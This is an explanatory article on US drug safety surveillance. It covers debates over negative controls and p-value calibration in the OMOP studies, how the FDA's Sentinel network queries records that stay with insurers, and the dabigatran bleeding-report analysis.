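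Doctors prescribe a drug differently once they know about a harm. The painkiller naproxen can cause bleeding in the digestive tract, so doctors avoid giving it to patients who have recently bled. In British medical records, Norén and colleagues found unusually few bleeds in the months before a first naproxen prescription. A self-controlled study that uses those months for comparison will exaggerate the harm. A cohort study will tend to miss the harm, because the people who get naproxen are already less prone to bleeding. Both errors favor self-controlled designs, which had the best scores in OMOP's larger experiment.

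Norén and colleagues also showed that the choice of test cases can reverse a ranking of methods, though they used spontaneous reports instead of health records. On 16,811 established side effects, simply counting the reports had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for disproportionality analysis. On 264 suspected side effects that European regulators had investigated, disproportionality analysis did better, with 0.74 to 0.71. This second test used only the reports available in 2004, around the time the investigations began. The second gap is small, and nobody made the same comparison for OMOP's methods, so it remains unclear how much of the self-controlled designs' lead came from the choice of harms.

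OMOP's former researchers largely accepted this criticism, and in 2018 Schuemie and colleagues gave it as one reason for replacing real positive controls with artificial ones. Norén and colleagues would prefer more tests on past suspicions, using only data from before anyone had noticed the harm. Such tests are closer to a regulator's actual task, but the existing sets of cases were small.

### Errors in the answer key

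In 2016, critics searched the medical literature for evidence about 233 of OMOP's negative controls. They found that 21 did not meet OMOP's own criteria. For another 19, they found case reports or studies that linked the drug to the event, so 40 controls (17%) were wrong or doubtful. A pair's classification could also depend on whether OMOP's reference book cited a particular case report. If it did, the report could help make the pair a positive control, but if the book had missed the report, the same pair could become a negative control.

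If the drug in a supposed negative control really does cause the outcome, OMOP counted a correct alarm as a false one. The mistake also distorts calibration, which treats the real effect as bias. The estimated distribution of bias then tends to be too wide or too far to one side, and the calibrated test will miss more harms.

Schuemie and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2013, when they wrote that a few wrong controls would make little difference and that they found it hard to believe a large number were wrong. The 17% is more than "a few", but it cannot explain their results. Even if eight of the 46 bleeding controls (17%) were real harms, and all eight were among the 33 significant ones, 25 of the remaining 38 would still be false alarms, which would lower the false alarm rate from 72% to 66%.

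Negative controls are harder to choose for new drugs. OHDSI's *Method Validity* acknowledges that researchers rarely document the absence of a causal link, so the choice usually rests on a lack of evidence for one. That is reasonable when many people have studied the drug and the outcome, but for a completely new drug, the lack of evidence probably means only that nobody has looked. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes a form of calibration that tolerates some invalid controls. In simulations, it detected real effects better than the standard version.

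### Whether a new drug shares the controls' bias

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) made the most serious challenge to calibration, in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*. The formula works only if the bias in the new question comes from the same distribution as the bias in the controls. This may not hold for a new drug, because doctors' prescribing habits and the alternative treatments change in the years after approval, and the control drugs are usually older. In one of their simulations, bias tripled the odds of the outcome for the controls but had almost no effect for the new question, and calibration failed.

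Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen found that mild departures from the assumption made the calibrated test too conservative, while extreme ones could produce too many false alarms. Nobody knows how far real studies depart from it. The two researchers called routine use of the method "premature" and recommended describing random error and bias separately.

Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, replied that the simulation was unrealistic because a researcher who saw a threefold risk for every negative control would abandon the study. In practice, they wrote, controls err by different amounts and in both directions, so the bias in a new question will probably fall within their range. To get around the problem with new drugs, they suggested keeping the drug and varying the outcome. For example, a researcher studying a new painkiller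 could check whether its users seem to have more ingrown toenails.

Schuemie and colleagues' main evidence was a leave-one-out test, in which they calibrated each control using only the others. About 5% of controls then came out significant, as they should. But this shows only that the controls resemble one another. They conceded that they had no evidence for questions outside the set, and it is hard to see how they could get any, because a new question has no known answer to check against. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* later found in simulations that calibration worked best against unmeasured confounding and less well when the controls were unsuitable.

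The two sides agree that calibration makes real harms harder to detect. In the invented example above, with m = 0.10 and s = 0.20, an ordinary test would flag a harmless drug 28% of the time, and a calibrated test 5% of the time. If the drug raised the risk by 50%, though, the ordinary test would detect the harm 80% of the time and the calibrated test only 37%, a serious drawback for a regulator worried about missing harms.

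Schuemie and colleagues blame the biased study for this, not the calibration. They compared bleeding in users of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, without adjusting for differences between the patients. The bias was so large that no relative risk between 0.6 and 2.1 could have become significant with any amount of data. When they matched similar patients using propensity scores, most of the bias disappeared and calibration changed little. They suggest that a regulator who has only a biased study and fears missing a harm could keep the calibrated p-value and act on a higher threshold than 0.05. The regulator would then still know the rate of false alarms.

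### Studies designed for one question

OMOP ran every method on every drug-outcome pair, whereas an epidemiologist would normally design a study around a particular drug and harm. Gagne and Schneeweiss objected to this lack of tailoring in 2013, and OMOP's researchers answered the same year in *Response to Comment on 'Empirical assessment of methods for risk identification'*.

Gruber, Chakravarty and colleagues later reviewed the results of the 53-pair experiment in *Design and analysis choices for safety surveillance evaluations* (2016). Gruber was then at Harvard Pilgrim, which runs Sentinel's Operations Center. The team found many combinations of drug, outcome and method that no researcher would have chosen. Among the seven pairs with plausible designs, two still produced consistently wrong results, in which benzodiazepines seemed to cause kidney failure and digestive bleeding. For bleeding,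 the team found an excess of medical procedures on the first day of treatment, and leaving out that day largely removed the false association.

This supports the objection, but it relies on some hindsight. The team looked for a mistake because it already believed that benzodiazepines do not cause bleeding. With a new drug, researchers might have mistaken the same pattern for a real harm.

Tailoring the set of control drugs did not remove the bias in the sertraline study either. In 2013, Schuemie and colleagues excluded six control drugs that doctors give for ulcers or anemia, because their users were expected to have more bleeding. The average bias in the case-control design fell only from a factor of about 2.5 to about 2.1.

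A better study design can greatly reduce false alarms, and negative controls can show whether it did. In an example that Madigan (2019) presented, 68% of the negative controls were statistically significant in a crude comparison, 16% after adjustment with propensity scores, and 4% when calibration was added. Most of the improvement came from the design, but without the controls nobody would have known that the adjusted study still had three times the expected rate of false alarms.

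### From p-values to confidence intervals

Regulators also need to know how large a harm is. OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals* assumes by default that bias is the same whatever the true effect. If so, the bias can be corrected by subtracting m from the estimate and using the larger total spread. The invented drug's relative risk then falls from 1.5 to 1.36, and its 95% interval widens from 1.12–2.01 to 0.83–2.22.

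Testing that assumption requires drugs with harmful effects of a known size. Real examples are scarce, so Schuemie and colleagues simulated such effects for their 2018 paper. If users of a drug have 100 ingrown toenails, none of them caused by the drug, adding 100 simulated cases doubles the risk. The researchers assigned the extra cases mostly to patients whose records predicted ingrown toenails, to preserve the recorded confounding. They could not preserve unrecorded confounding, so the method may underestimate bias.

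They tried it on four analyses with digestive bleeding as the outcome. Two compared the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin, and two examined SSRIs. The table shows how often the 95% intervals of the negative controls included the true value of 1.

| Analysis | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran and warfarin, no adjustment | 47% | 98% |
| Dabigatran and warfarin, matched patients | 88% | 94% |
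| SSRIs, case-control | 30% | 96% |
| SSRIs, self-controlled | 60% | 92% |

The intervals included the true effect even less often when it was large. For artificial harms with a relative risk of 4, only 6% of the case-control intervals included that value before calibration.

Researchers have since used calibration in much larger projects, including the comparison of four databases, where it brought the results closer to agreement. *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, a study of the drug class that includes semaglutide, used up to 60 negative controls for each comparison in each database. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines calibration with a correction for the extra false alarms that come from repeatedly testing the same data as they accumulate. In the study of stress and skin disease,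 calibration removed all ten false alarms, but afterwards none of the study's eight main results was statistically significant.

### Sentinel's negative-control projects

Sentinel has two projects of its own to develop methods that use negative controls, funded with $2.25 million from the fees that drug companies pay the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry representatives that November, the projects grew out of the companies' requests for methods that would work in both safety and effectiveness studies. Both projects were on schedule to finish by September 30, 2027, but had not yet produced any lessons. At a meeting on December 4, 2025, the FDA did not request more funding for the work because it expected to complete both projects.

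## How Sentinel queries records that stay with their holders

The FDA has no direct access to the records that Sentinel searches and keeps no copies of them, according to the agency's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. The records stay with the network's data partners, which are the insurers, health systems and universities that store them and control who can use them. The FDA sends its questions to the partners and, in most cases, gets back only summary tables.

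### One query from start to finish

Suppose the FDA receives spontaneous reports of kidney failure in people taking a new painkiller, and its scientists want to know whether kidney failure is more common with this drug than with an older one. They first have to decide which patients to include, which diagnosis codes count as kidney failure, and how long after a prescription to keep counting cases. OMOP's experiments showed how much these choices can change a result.

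The scientists would probably include only people who had been with their insurer for at least six months before their first prescription and had taken neither drug in that time. Otherwise, someone who had taken the new painkiller for a year and then changed insurers would look like a new user.

The FDA sends the design to the Operations Center at Harvard Pilgrim. For a routine question, the Center adapts one of the ready-made programs in ARIA, the part of Sentinel that meets the FDA's legal duty of active surveillance. Its staff enter the drugs, diagnoses and time limits. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes three levels of analysis: simple counts and rates, comparisons between groups, and repeated monitoring as new data come in. The programs are written in SAS, a statistical language, and anyone can download the code.

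Sentinel then sends the program to the partners that have suitable records. *PopMedNet* (Dee and colleagues, 2022) describes software that Sentinel has used to send programs and collect results. A partner's staff receive the request, review it, run the program on their own data and upload the results. For the painkiller question, the results would be tables showing how many people started each drug, how long they took it and how many had kidney failure, perhaps split by age and sex.

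The Operations Center combines the tables. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Sentinel System Principles and Policies* (2019), the network's rulebook, it typically gives the FDA the combined result and each partner's result, usually without the partners' names. The FDA can therefore see whether the databases disagree, as OMOP's often did, but usually can't tell which insurer's results differ from the rest.

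| Who | What they normally see |
|---|---|
| Data partner | Full records of its own members or patients |
| Operations Center | Summary tables from each partner, and sometimes individual records without names or other direct identifiers |
| FDA | Results for each unnamed partner and for all partners combined |

Everyone involved has to keep the query confidential until the FDA decides otherwise. The rulebook also bans participants from trading on unpublished results, since early news of a drug's safety could move its maker's share price. The final results go on Sentinel's public website.

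### A common layout for the records

The same program can run at many organizations because each partner has copied its records into the Sentinel common data model. The model has separate tables for data such as enrollment, dispensed drugs, diagnoses, procedures and deaths. Weeks and Pardee report that Sentinel borrowed its table names from an existing research network of health maintenance organizations, which made it easier for members of that network to join.

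The rates depend on the enrollment table, which records when each person was covered. If a woman was enrolled all year and her insurer received no bill for kidney failure, she probably did not go to the hospital with it. But if she left the insurer in March, the lack of a bill in June does not show whether she was hospitalized, so the program stops counting her person-time when her coverage ends.

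The model has grown as the FDA's questions have changed. According to the Operations Center, the model gained tables in 2016 for drugs and transfusions given in hospitals, and a link between mothers and their infants in 2018. A table added in 2023 holds information that software extracted from doctors' notes.

Sentinel keeps the medical codes from the original records, while OMOP translates them into a standard vocabulary and stores the originals alongside. American insurers recorded angioedema as 995.1 through September 2015 and have used T78.3 since then. A Sentinel program has to list both codes, but an OMOP program can search for a single standard concept that covers them.

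The Operations Center argues that keeping the original codes avoids the loss of detail that translation often causes. This is reasonable when the records all come from one country and use a few familiar coding systems. Translating codes, as OMOP does, is more attractive when a study includes hospitals in several countries, though somebody has to maintain the translations. OMOP's layout also makes searches fast, and OMOP comes with software for people who don't write programs. Sentinel's plainer tables are easier for an analyst to read directly.

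To test whether the choice of data model affects a drug study, Xu, Zhou and colleagues converted the same Humana insurance claims from 2007 to 2012 into both models in *A Comparative Assessment of Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership and Mini-Sentinel Common Data Models*. They studied six positive controls, which are drug-outcome pairs with an established link, using both a high-dimensional propensity score and a self-controlled case series. Since the patients were the same, any difference in results had to come from the conversion or from the programs written for each model. The study could not test whether either model produced more false alarms, because it included no pairs known to be unrelated. Ryan and Madigan's earlier work for OMOP suggests that the choice of vocabulary matters much less than the choice of study design or database.

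### Quality checks and delays

Each partner periodically updates its copy with new records. Before anyone can use the new version in a study, the partner must run the Operations Center's checking software, which tests more than 900 features of the data and lists errors and oddities for the partner to review.

The Center groups the checks into three levels. The first and simplest checks one variable at a time and would catch an impossible code for a patient's sex. The second compares variables and would catch a hospital discharge dated before the admission. The third checks for unlikely patterns over time, such as prescriptions suddenly falling by half one April, most likely because a batch of pharmacy bills had not arrived.

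These checks are good at finding copying errors and gaps in the data, but they cannot show whether a doctor made the right diagnosis or whether a hospital chose a code because it paid better.

They also take time, and the bills arrive late. Each partner's data end on a different date. In figures updated in October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative (2025) warned that the data for 2024, and possibly for 2023, were probably incomplete. It attributed a drop in members in 2021 to the end of the available data from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Those Medicaid records would show no users of a drug that reached the market in 2023, even if many people on Medicaid were taking it.

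Studies of infants are delayed further because the program needs up to a year after a birth to match a mother with her child, who must first receive an identifier. These delays make Sentinel poorly suited to detecting harm in the first months after a drug's approval, though it can quickly answer questions about a drug that has been in use for several years.

### Combining sites without patient records

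Suppose three partners return these tables for the painkiller question:

| Site | New drug: events / person-years | Older drug: events / person-years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 20,000 | 30 / 20,000 | 1.33 |
| B | 12 / 10,000 | 20 / 20,000 | 1.20 |
| C | 9 / 5,000 | 10 / 10,000 | 1.80 |
| Simple total | 61 / 35,000 | 60 / 50,000 | 1.45 |

The simple total is misleading. Even on the older drug, patients at site A have kidney failure 1.5 times as often as patients at the other two sites. Site A also supplies 57% of the patient time on the new drug but only 40% of the patient time on the older one, so in the total, some of the difference between the sites looks like an effect of the new drug.

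The *Mantel-Haenszel* method avoids this by comparing the drugs within each site before combining the results:

Rate ratio = Σ(a × T₀ / T) / Σ(b × T₁ / T)

Here a and b are the numbers of events on the new and older drugs, T₁ and T₀ are the person-years on each, and T is the site's total. Σ is the sum over all the sites.

| Site | a × T₀ / T | b × T₁ / T |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 × 20,000 / 40,000 = 20 | 30 × 20,000 / 40,000 = 15 |
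| B | 12 × 20,000 / 30,000 = 8 | 20 × 10,000 / 30,000 = 6.67 |
| C | 9 × 10,000 / 15,000 = 6 | 10 × 5,000 / 15,000 = 3.33 |
| Total | 34 | 25 |

The combined rate ratio is 34/25, or 1.36. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.95, so the new drug might nearly double the risk or make no difference.

The formula uses only the twelve numbers in the first table, so the Operations Center would have got exactly the same answer from the patients' individual records. Leaving the records with their holders does not make a calculation like this one less accurate.

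### What summary tables cannot do

The 1.36 may be due to confounding if the people taking the two drugs differ in other ways, for example if doctors give the new painkiller to sicker patients. The Operations Center could ask for tables split by age, but it would also want to adjust for sex, diabetes, heart disease, other medicines and much else. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient make more than a million possible combinations. Most cells of such a table would be empty, and many of the others would describe a single person, so the table would protect privacy little better than a list of patients.

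A propensity score reduces all these facts to one number, the estimated chance of getting the new drug. Each partner can calculate the scores on its own computers, sort its patients into groups with similar scores and send back a small table for each group. With two groups, site A's table might look like this:

| Chance of getting the new drug | New drug: events / person-years | Older drug: events / person-years | Rate per 1,000 person-years |
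|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8 / 8,000 | 14 / 14,000 | 1.0 for both |
| Higher | 32 / 12,000 | 16 / 6,000 | 2.7 for both |

The totals are the same as before, but the drugs now have equal rates within each group. Site A's apparent 33% increase in risk came entirely from differences between the patients. If the Center treats the two groups as separate sites in the Mantel-Haenszel formula and leaves B and C unchanged, the combined rate ratio falls from 1.36 to 1.16. A real study would use more groups and divide the patients at every site.

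The score can account only for facts that the partner has recorded and that the scientists choose before the program runs. If someone later suspects that gout explains the result, the Center cannot use the tables to adjust for gout and has to send out another query.

*Distributed regression* is more flexible. Regression estimates how an outcome changes with each of several factors while holding the others constant. It normally runs on a file with one row per patient, but it uses the rows only to calculate certain sums. For example, fitting a straight line relating blood pressure to age requires the number of patients and the totals of age, blood pressure, age squared and age times blood pressure. Each partner can send those five numbers, and the Center can add each one across partners and get the same line it would have got from the pooled rows.

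Estimating the risk of an event usually takes several rounds. The Center sends out provisional estimates, the partners return sums calculated from them, and the Center uses the sums to improve the estimates. This continues until the estimates stop changing. If staff at every partner had to handle each round by hand, one study could take weeks. *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* describes how to automate the exchange within Sentinel for the common types of regression.

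Distributed regression is mathematically sound, but *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* warns that human errors, incompatible software and firewall restrictions can stop the calculation or bias its results. If the rows were pooled, an analyst could try a new model in minutes without needing a dozen organizations to have their computers ready.

### Going back to the medical chart

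A bill with a code for kidney failure does not prove that the patient had kidney failure. The doctor may have been ruling it out, or a clerk may have picked the wrong code. Suppose the true rates are 2 per 1,000 person-years on the new drug and 1 on the older one, and false codes add 1 per 1,000 to both. The recorded rates are then 3 and 2, and a doubling of the risk looks like an increase of 50%.

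The remedy is to read a sample of the patients' medical charts. An insurer doesn't usually hold the charts, but it knows who the patients are and which hospitals sent the bills. Under the 2019 rulebook, a partner can use names and other direct identifiers to obtain more clinical information, and can share patient information with a hospital to confirm a case. The partner must remove the direct identifiers before sending anything to the Operations Center. In 2020, Sentinel's data model gained a table that shows where care took place, which makes it easier to find the right chart.

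A federally assisted drug or alcohol treatment program needs the patient's permission before releasing a chart that would reveal the patient was treated there.

The FDA (2019) chose to keep the ability to trace a case in this way as one of the features of its third contract for the network. Tracing depends on a partner that knows who its patients are. A central store of records without names would need another way to link a record back to the hospital, such as a key that the original holder keeps.

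### Small counts and the right to refuse

Even without names, a table that shows one case of a rare disease in a thinly populated area might let a neighbor guess who the patient is. Abbott reports in *The Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* that partners look for such information before they send results. Marsha Raebel, who led the Sentinel work at Kaiser Permanente, told Abbott that the layers of protection made re-identification a theoretical concern rather than a realistic one.

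Hiding small counts would protect patients, but it would also hide rare harms, which are often the reason for using so large a network. In the invented example, site C, which had the most worrying result, had 9 events on the new drug and 10 on the older one. If it withheld every count below 11, the Center would have to leave the site out, and the combined rate ratio would fall from 1.36 to 1.29. Sentinel reduces the risk to patients by limiting who can see the tables, most of which stay within the Operations Center and the FDA.

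Partners can also object to a query. Congress did not require insurers or health systems to share data with the FDA, so they take part voluntarily. A sample policy for networks that use PopMedNet lets the data holder accept or reject each query. In Sentinel, the FDA needs every participating partner's permission before reusing data from one query for another purpose.

In practice, refusals seem to be very rare. Richard Platt, who led the Operations Center, could not recall a partner turning down a query it had relevant data for. The partners' contracts require a certain level of performance and set deadlines for returning results, so a partner that refused repeatedly would presumably have trouble keeping its contract. Platt had good reason to describe the network as harmonious, though, and several partners declined to be interviewed for Abbott's study.

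Partners could distort Sentinel's results if they used their right to refuse selectively. An insurer might decline a query that could embarrass it, and the combined result would then contain an error that the FDA could not measure. Sentinel has probably avoided this because its questions are about other companies' products, so insurers have little to lose if a drug turns out to be dangerous.

### Why the records stay where they are

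Congress gave the FDA targets for the number of patients but, according to Abbott, no money for the system and no power to demand the records. A small team at the agency had to persuade the holders to take part, and the design depended largely on what they would accept. Raebel said Kaiser would not have accepted a central database.

Privacy was the most obvious reason to leave records with their holders, but the holders had commercial reasons too. Their records help them negotiate contracts and can be worth money to drug companies. The same records could also show that a hospital has too many complications or that an insurer wrongly denies claims. Lawyers looking for malpractice cases would have found a central database more tempting.

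The partners also know their own data. One of Abbott's interviewees described every data set as "different and quirky". An insurer's staff might know, for example, that a fall in prescriptions began when another company took over the pharmacy benefit, while an outsider might mistake it for a real change in drug use.

In May 2009, Harvard Pilgrim compared several designs in a report for the FDA. It recommended leaving the records with their holders, putting them into a common data model and having one center write the programs. The FDA then asked for bids to run such a system, and Harvard Pilgrim won. The recommended design suited an organization with Harvard Pilgrim's experience, but the OMOP survey of record holders had also found that they strongly preferred to keep their own records.

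The FDA and Harvard Pilgrim accepted that a central store of records would have had advantages for analysis, but they expected that a distributed network could in principle do the same things and would attract more partners.

The FDA also promised to study only safety. Its lawyers believed it could have used the network for other purposes, such as comparing how well treatments work, but doing so might have alarmed the partners and started a political fight. Platt described Sentinel as 15% technical and 85% governance.

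### The legal basis

Privacy law did not require the FDA to leave the records with their holders. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on the privacy of health records, insurers and health systems can give patient information, including names, to a public health authority without the patients' permission. The FDA is such an authority, and the Operations Center and the partners also count as public health authorities when they work on Sentinel, because they act under contract with the FDA.

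Sentinel's policy is to request only the minimum information needed to answer each query, and the FDA receives no personally identifiable information. According to Abbott, the FDA's team found the law fairly simple compared with people's expectations about privacy. The distributed design was mainly a response to those expectations.

Federal rules normally require an ethics board to review research on human subjects. The government office that administers those rules decided they do not apply to Sentinel, because its work is public health practice, not research. Sentinel studies can therefore start without approval from each partner's ethics board, which must save a good deal of time. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, for example, used data from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid program without ethics board oversight or the patients' consent.

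*HIPAA and Common Rule Compliance in the Sentinel Initiative* (Rosati, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2018) discusses these exemptions at length. They cover only the FDA's work, so a partner that uses its own copy of the tables for research has to follow the ordinary rules. Each partner is also responsible for checking whether state law restricts what it can send.

### Contracts and payments

Harvard Pilgrim has run the network since the pilot, under a series of FDA contracts:

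| Award | Length | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, pilot | Five years | $120 million |
| 2014, full system | Five years | Up to $150 million |
| 2019, operations and innovation | Five years | Up to $220 million |

The first two figures come from Abbott. The Pink Sheet's *"Mini Sentinel" With Harvard Gets FDA Halfway To Health Record Target* gave the pilot's value as $72 million over four years, so the FDA probably extended the contract later. Harvard Medical School reported the figure for 2019. That year's award also went to a second group, led by Deloitte Consulting, and created the Operations Center, the Innovation Center and a center for outreach. The FDA has since signed a bridge contract (in 2026) while it plans a centralized successor, Sentinel 3.0.

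The FDA's team paid for the network from the general budget of the agency's drug center. It avoided asking Congress for special funding because it expected lawmakers to want quick and showy results. The team therefore had time to build the network slowly, starting with small contracts for studies of privacy, data sources and possible designs.

Partners receive roughly what it costs them to take part. Kaiser, for example, bills the FDA for its work and makes no profit. The agency turned away some organizations that wanted a lot of money but offered no new data. None of the people Abbott interviewed thought money attracted the partners. They mentioned a shared interest in drug safety, and Platt added that the partners' staff valued being named co-authors of scientific papers.

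Kaiser already kept its records in a standard layout much like Sentinel's, so converting them was fairly easy. Partners without such a layout have more work to do before they can answer their first query.

### The size of the network

Sentinel's official figures for the number of people in its database differ because they count different groups. The Sentinel Initiative's *Key Database Statistics* gave 500.1 million for data running to 2024, which includes everyone in the database. The Operations Center reported 371 million "unique patient identifiers" as of April 2024, counting only people with at least one day of both drug and medical coverage. This smaller group is the one that matters for most drug studies, which need records of both the prescription and the harm.

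| | April 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All identifiers | 500.1 million | 541.5 million |
| With drug and medical coverage | 371.5 million | 405.0 million |
| Of these, currently adding data | 128.7 million | 138.7 million |
| Person-years | 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |

Five years earlier, in 2019, far fewer people were adding new data to the network, and their number is the measure that matters most for new drugs. DIA Global Forum's *FDA's Sentinel System* put it at 70 million, out of more than 300 million people in the database.

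Even 405 million is more than the population of the United States, partly because the records go back to 2000 and include people who have died. Desai (2025) also warns in *Advances in Drug Safety Surveillance Infrastructure in the US FDA Sentinel* that someone who moves between partners' health plans may be counted twice. The Operations Center normally can't correct for this because it does not receive the names that would show two records belong to the same person.

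Double counting exaggerates the number of people but generally not the person-years, since most people who change insurers stop adding time at one when they start at the other. More seriously, nobody can follow them from one insurer to the next. If a woman takes a drug under one insurer and has a heart attack under the next, the first has no record of the heart attack and the second may have no record of the drug.

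The average follow-up is short for the same reason. Dividing 1.5 billion person-years by 405 million identifiers gives 3.7 years per identifier, and some of that time comes in separate periods of coverage. The network has a huge number of people for studying harms that appear within weeks or months, but far fewer for studying a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

The number of data partners has fallen while the database has grown. Abbott counted around 18, and the Sentinel Initiative now lists 13. Five are parts of Kaiser Permanente. The others include the insurers Aetna, Humana and Elevance, and two universities that supply government insurance data. Duke has Medicare and Medicaid records, and Vanderbilt has Tennessee's Medicaid records. The universities run the queries but did not pay the bills, so they may lack the inside knowledge that is supposed to be an advantage of the design.

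### How drug companies get answers

Drug companies cannot query Sentinel directly, and the FDA cannot give them access because it does not control the records. They can instead go through Innovation in Medical Evidence Development and Surveillance (IMEDS), the Reagan-Udall Foundation program that took over OMOP's laboratory. IMEDS works with Harvard Pilgrim and some of Sentinel's data partners. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Engage Sentinel*, companies and researchers can use the program to investigate a suspected harm, study a drug after approval or assess whether measures to reduce its risks are working.

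Like Sentinel, IMEDS has its partners run the programs and keep the records. The Reagan-Udall Foundation for the FDA's *IMEDS Policies and Procedures* (2024) lists the IMEDS and Sentinel databases as separate terms, along with the safety studies that the FDA can require of a manufacturer.

A company with its own health records can also convert them to Sentinel's data model and run the same free programs that the FDA uses. Its results would then be easier to compare with the FDA's, although they would still come from different patients.

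## Dabigatran: when reports of bleeding and measured rates disagreed

The FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran on October 19, 2010, for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Boehringer Ingelheim sells it as Pradaxa. Doctors had relied for nearly 60 years on warfarin, which requires regular blood tests to keep the dose right.

Any blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. In RE-LY, the trial of about 18,000 patients that supported dabigatran's approval, major bleeding was about as common with dabigatran as with warfarin. At the main dose the FDA approved, people on dabigatran had fewer bleeds in the brain but more in the stomach and intestines.

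### A surge of reports

By the end of August 2011, about 371,000 Americans had filled a prescription for dabigatran at a retail pharmacy. The FDA received more safety reports about dabigatran that year than about any other drug, according to the New England Journal of Medicine's blog. In one count of the agency's reports, dabigatran was the main suspected cause of 2,347 cases of bleeding, 348 of them fatal. Warfarin was the main suspected cause of only 647 cases, 46 of them fatal, although insurance records from 2010 and 2011 show far more people starting warfarin than dabigatran.

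Either dabigatran was causing more bleeding than warfarin, or doctors were reporting more of the bleeding it caused. When the FDA (2011) announced its review of the reports in December, it gave reasons why the second was likely. Warfarin is well known to cause bleeding, so few doctors or patients report it. A bleed on a new drug is more noteworthy, and publicity brings in further reports. At the time, doctors also had no proven way to reverse dabigatran's effect quickly, which may have made its bleeds more alarming.

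This pattern is called *stimulated reporting*. Suppose a new drug and an old one each cause 1,000 serious bleeds a year. If doctors report 10% of the bleeds on the new drug and 1% of those on the old one, the FDA receives 100 reports about the new drug and 10 about the old one, so the new drug looks ten times as dangerous though both cause the same number of bleeds.

Bleeding made up 26% of the reports on dabigatran and 32% of those on warfarin, so dabigatran also had a surplus of reports about other problems. This fits a general tendency to report more about a new drug, but it doesn't show how often either drug caused bleeding.

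The FDA also reviewed the individual case reports. According to MM+M (2013), a trade magazine, the review found no new risk factors for bleeding and generally no sign that doctors were using the drug incorrectly. To find out whether the bleeding rate was unusually high, the agency needed to know how many people were taking each drug.

### The Mini-Sentinel count

The FDA's *Modular Program Report* describes a query sent to the data partners in its Mini-Sentinel pilot on August 1, 2012, using one of the network's ready-made programs. The query covered the period from dabigatran's approval to December 31, 2011.

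The program looked for people who had started either drug after at least 183 days of drug and medical coverage. During those 183 days, they had to have a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and could not have taken either drug or had the type of bleed under study. The program then counted bleeds that led to a hospital stay or emergency visit while the patient was taking the drug, or within ten days after the supply ran out.

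| | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,599 | 43,541 |
| Digestive bleeds | 16 | 160 |
| Digestive bleeds per 100,000 days | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Brain bleeds | 8 | 109 |
| Brain bleeds per 100,000 days | 0.8 | 2.4 |

(The number of users differs slightly for brain bleeds, because the program excluded people with an earlier bleed of the same type.)

Both kinds of bleeding were more than twice as common with warfarin. Changing who was included made little difference. Including people who had recently taken warfarin doubled the number of dabigatran users and raised their rate of digestive bleeding only to 2.0. When the FDA dropped the requirement for atrial fibrillation, the rates were 1.6 and 3.1. An FDA query sent in June had produced nearly the same result.

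In November, the FDA (2012) announced that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran than with warfarin, and left its advice to doctors unchanged. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), all of the FDA, presented the analysis in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Journal Watch (2013) quotes their description of the surge in reports as "a salient example of stimulated reporting".

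### The missing adjustment

The rates were unadjusted, so they could be badly confounded. The kidneys clear dabigatran, so a cautious doctor might choose warfarin for a patient with kidney disease. Such patients may bleed more whichever drug they take. Medicare records later showed that people starting dabigatran tended to be younger than those starting warfarin and were less likely to have chronic kidney disease. Both differences would make dabigatran look safer than it was.

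Southworth and colleagues acknowledged that they had not adjusted for differences between patients, and said the FDA was already conducting two studies that would. They also had no medical charts to confirm the diagnoses. They claimed only that the rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. That is easier to defend than a claim that the drug was safer, since confounding would have had to account for a more than twofold difference in rates for dabigatran to be the worse drug.

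There was already evidence, though, that dabigatran was worse for digestive bleeding. NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* summarizes a published objection that pooled the randomized trials and found that dabigatran raised the risk of digestive bleeding by 41% (95% confidence interval 28% to 55%). Because patients were assigned their drug at random, any preference doctors had for giving warfarin to sicker patients could not have affected this result. The FDA had called its count consistent with RE-LY. The two agreed on brain bleeding, but RE-LY had found more digestive bleeding with dabigatran, while the FDA's count showed less.

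The program's tables divide the bleeds into six age groups, so we can check how much of the problem was due to age. Among the warfarin users, 46% were 75 or older, compared with 34% of the dabigatran users. The unadjusted rate ratio for digestive bleeding is 0.44. Adjusting for age with the Mantel-Haenszel method raises it only to 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.81. Dabigatran still appears to halve the risk, so if confounding produced this result, most of it came from something other than age.

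### The adjusted studies

The first adjusted study used records from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The FDA conducted it with the agency that runs Medicare, outside Mini-Sentinel. The researchers compared 67,207 people who started dabigatran between October 2010 and December 2012 with the same number who started warfarin. They matched each pair by propensity score, using age, kidney disease, earlier bleeding, other medicines and many other characteristics. The FDA (2014) announced the results in May, and the full paper appeared in print in 2015.

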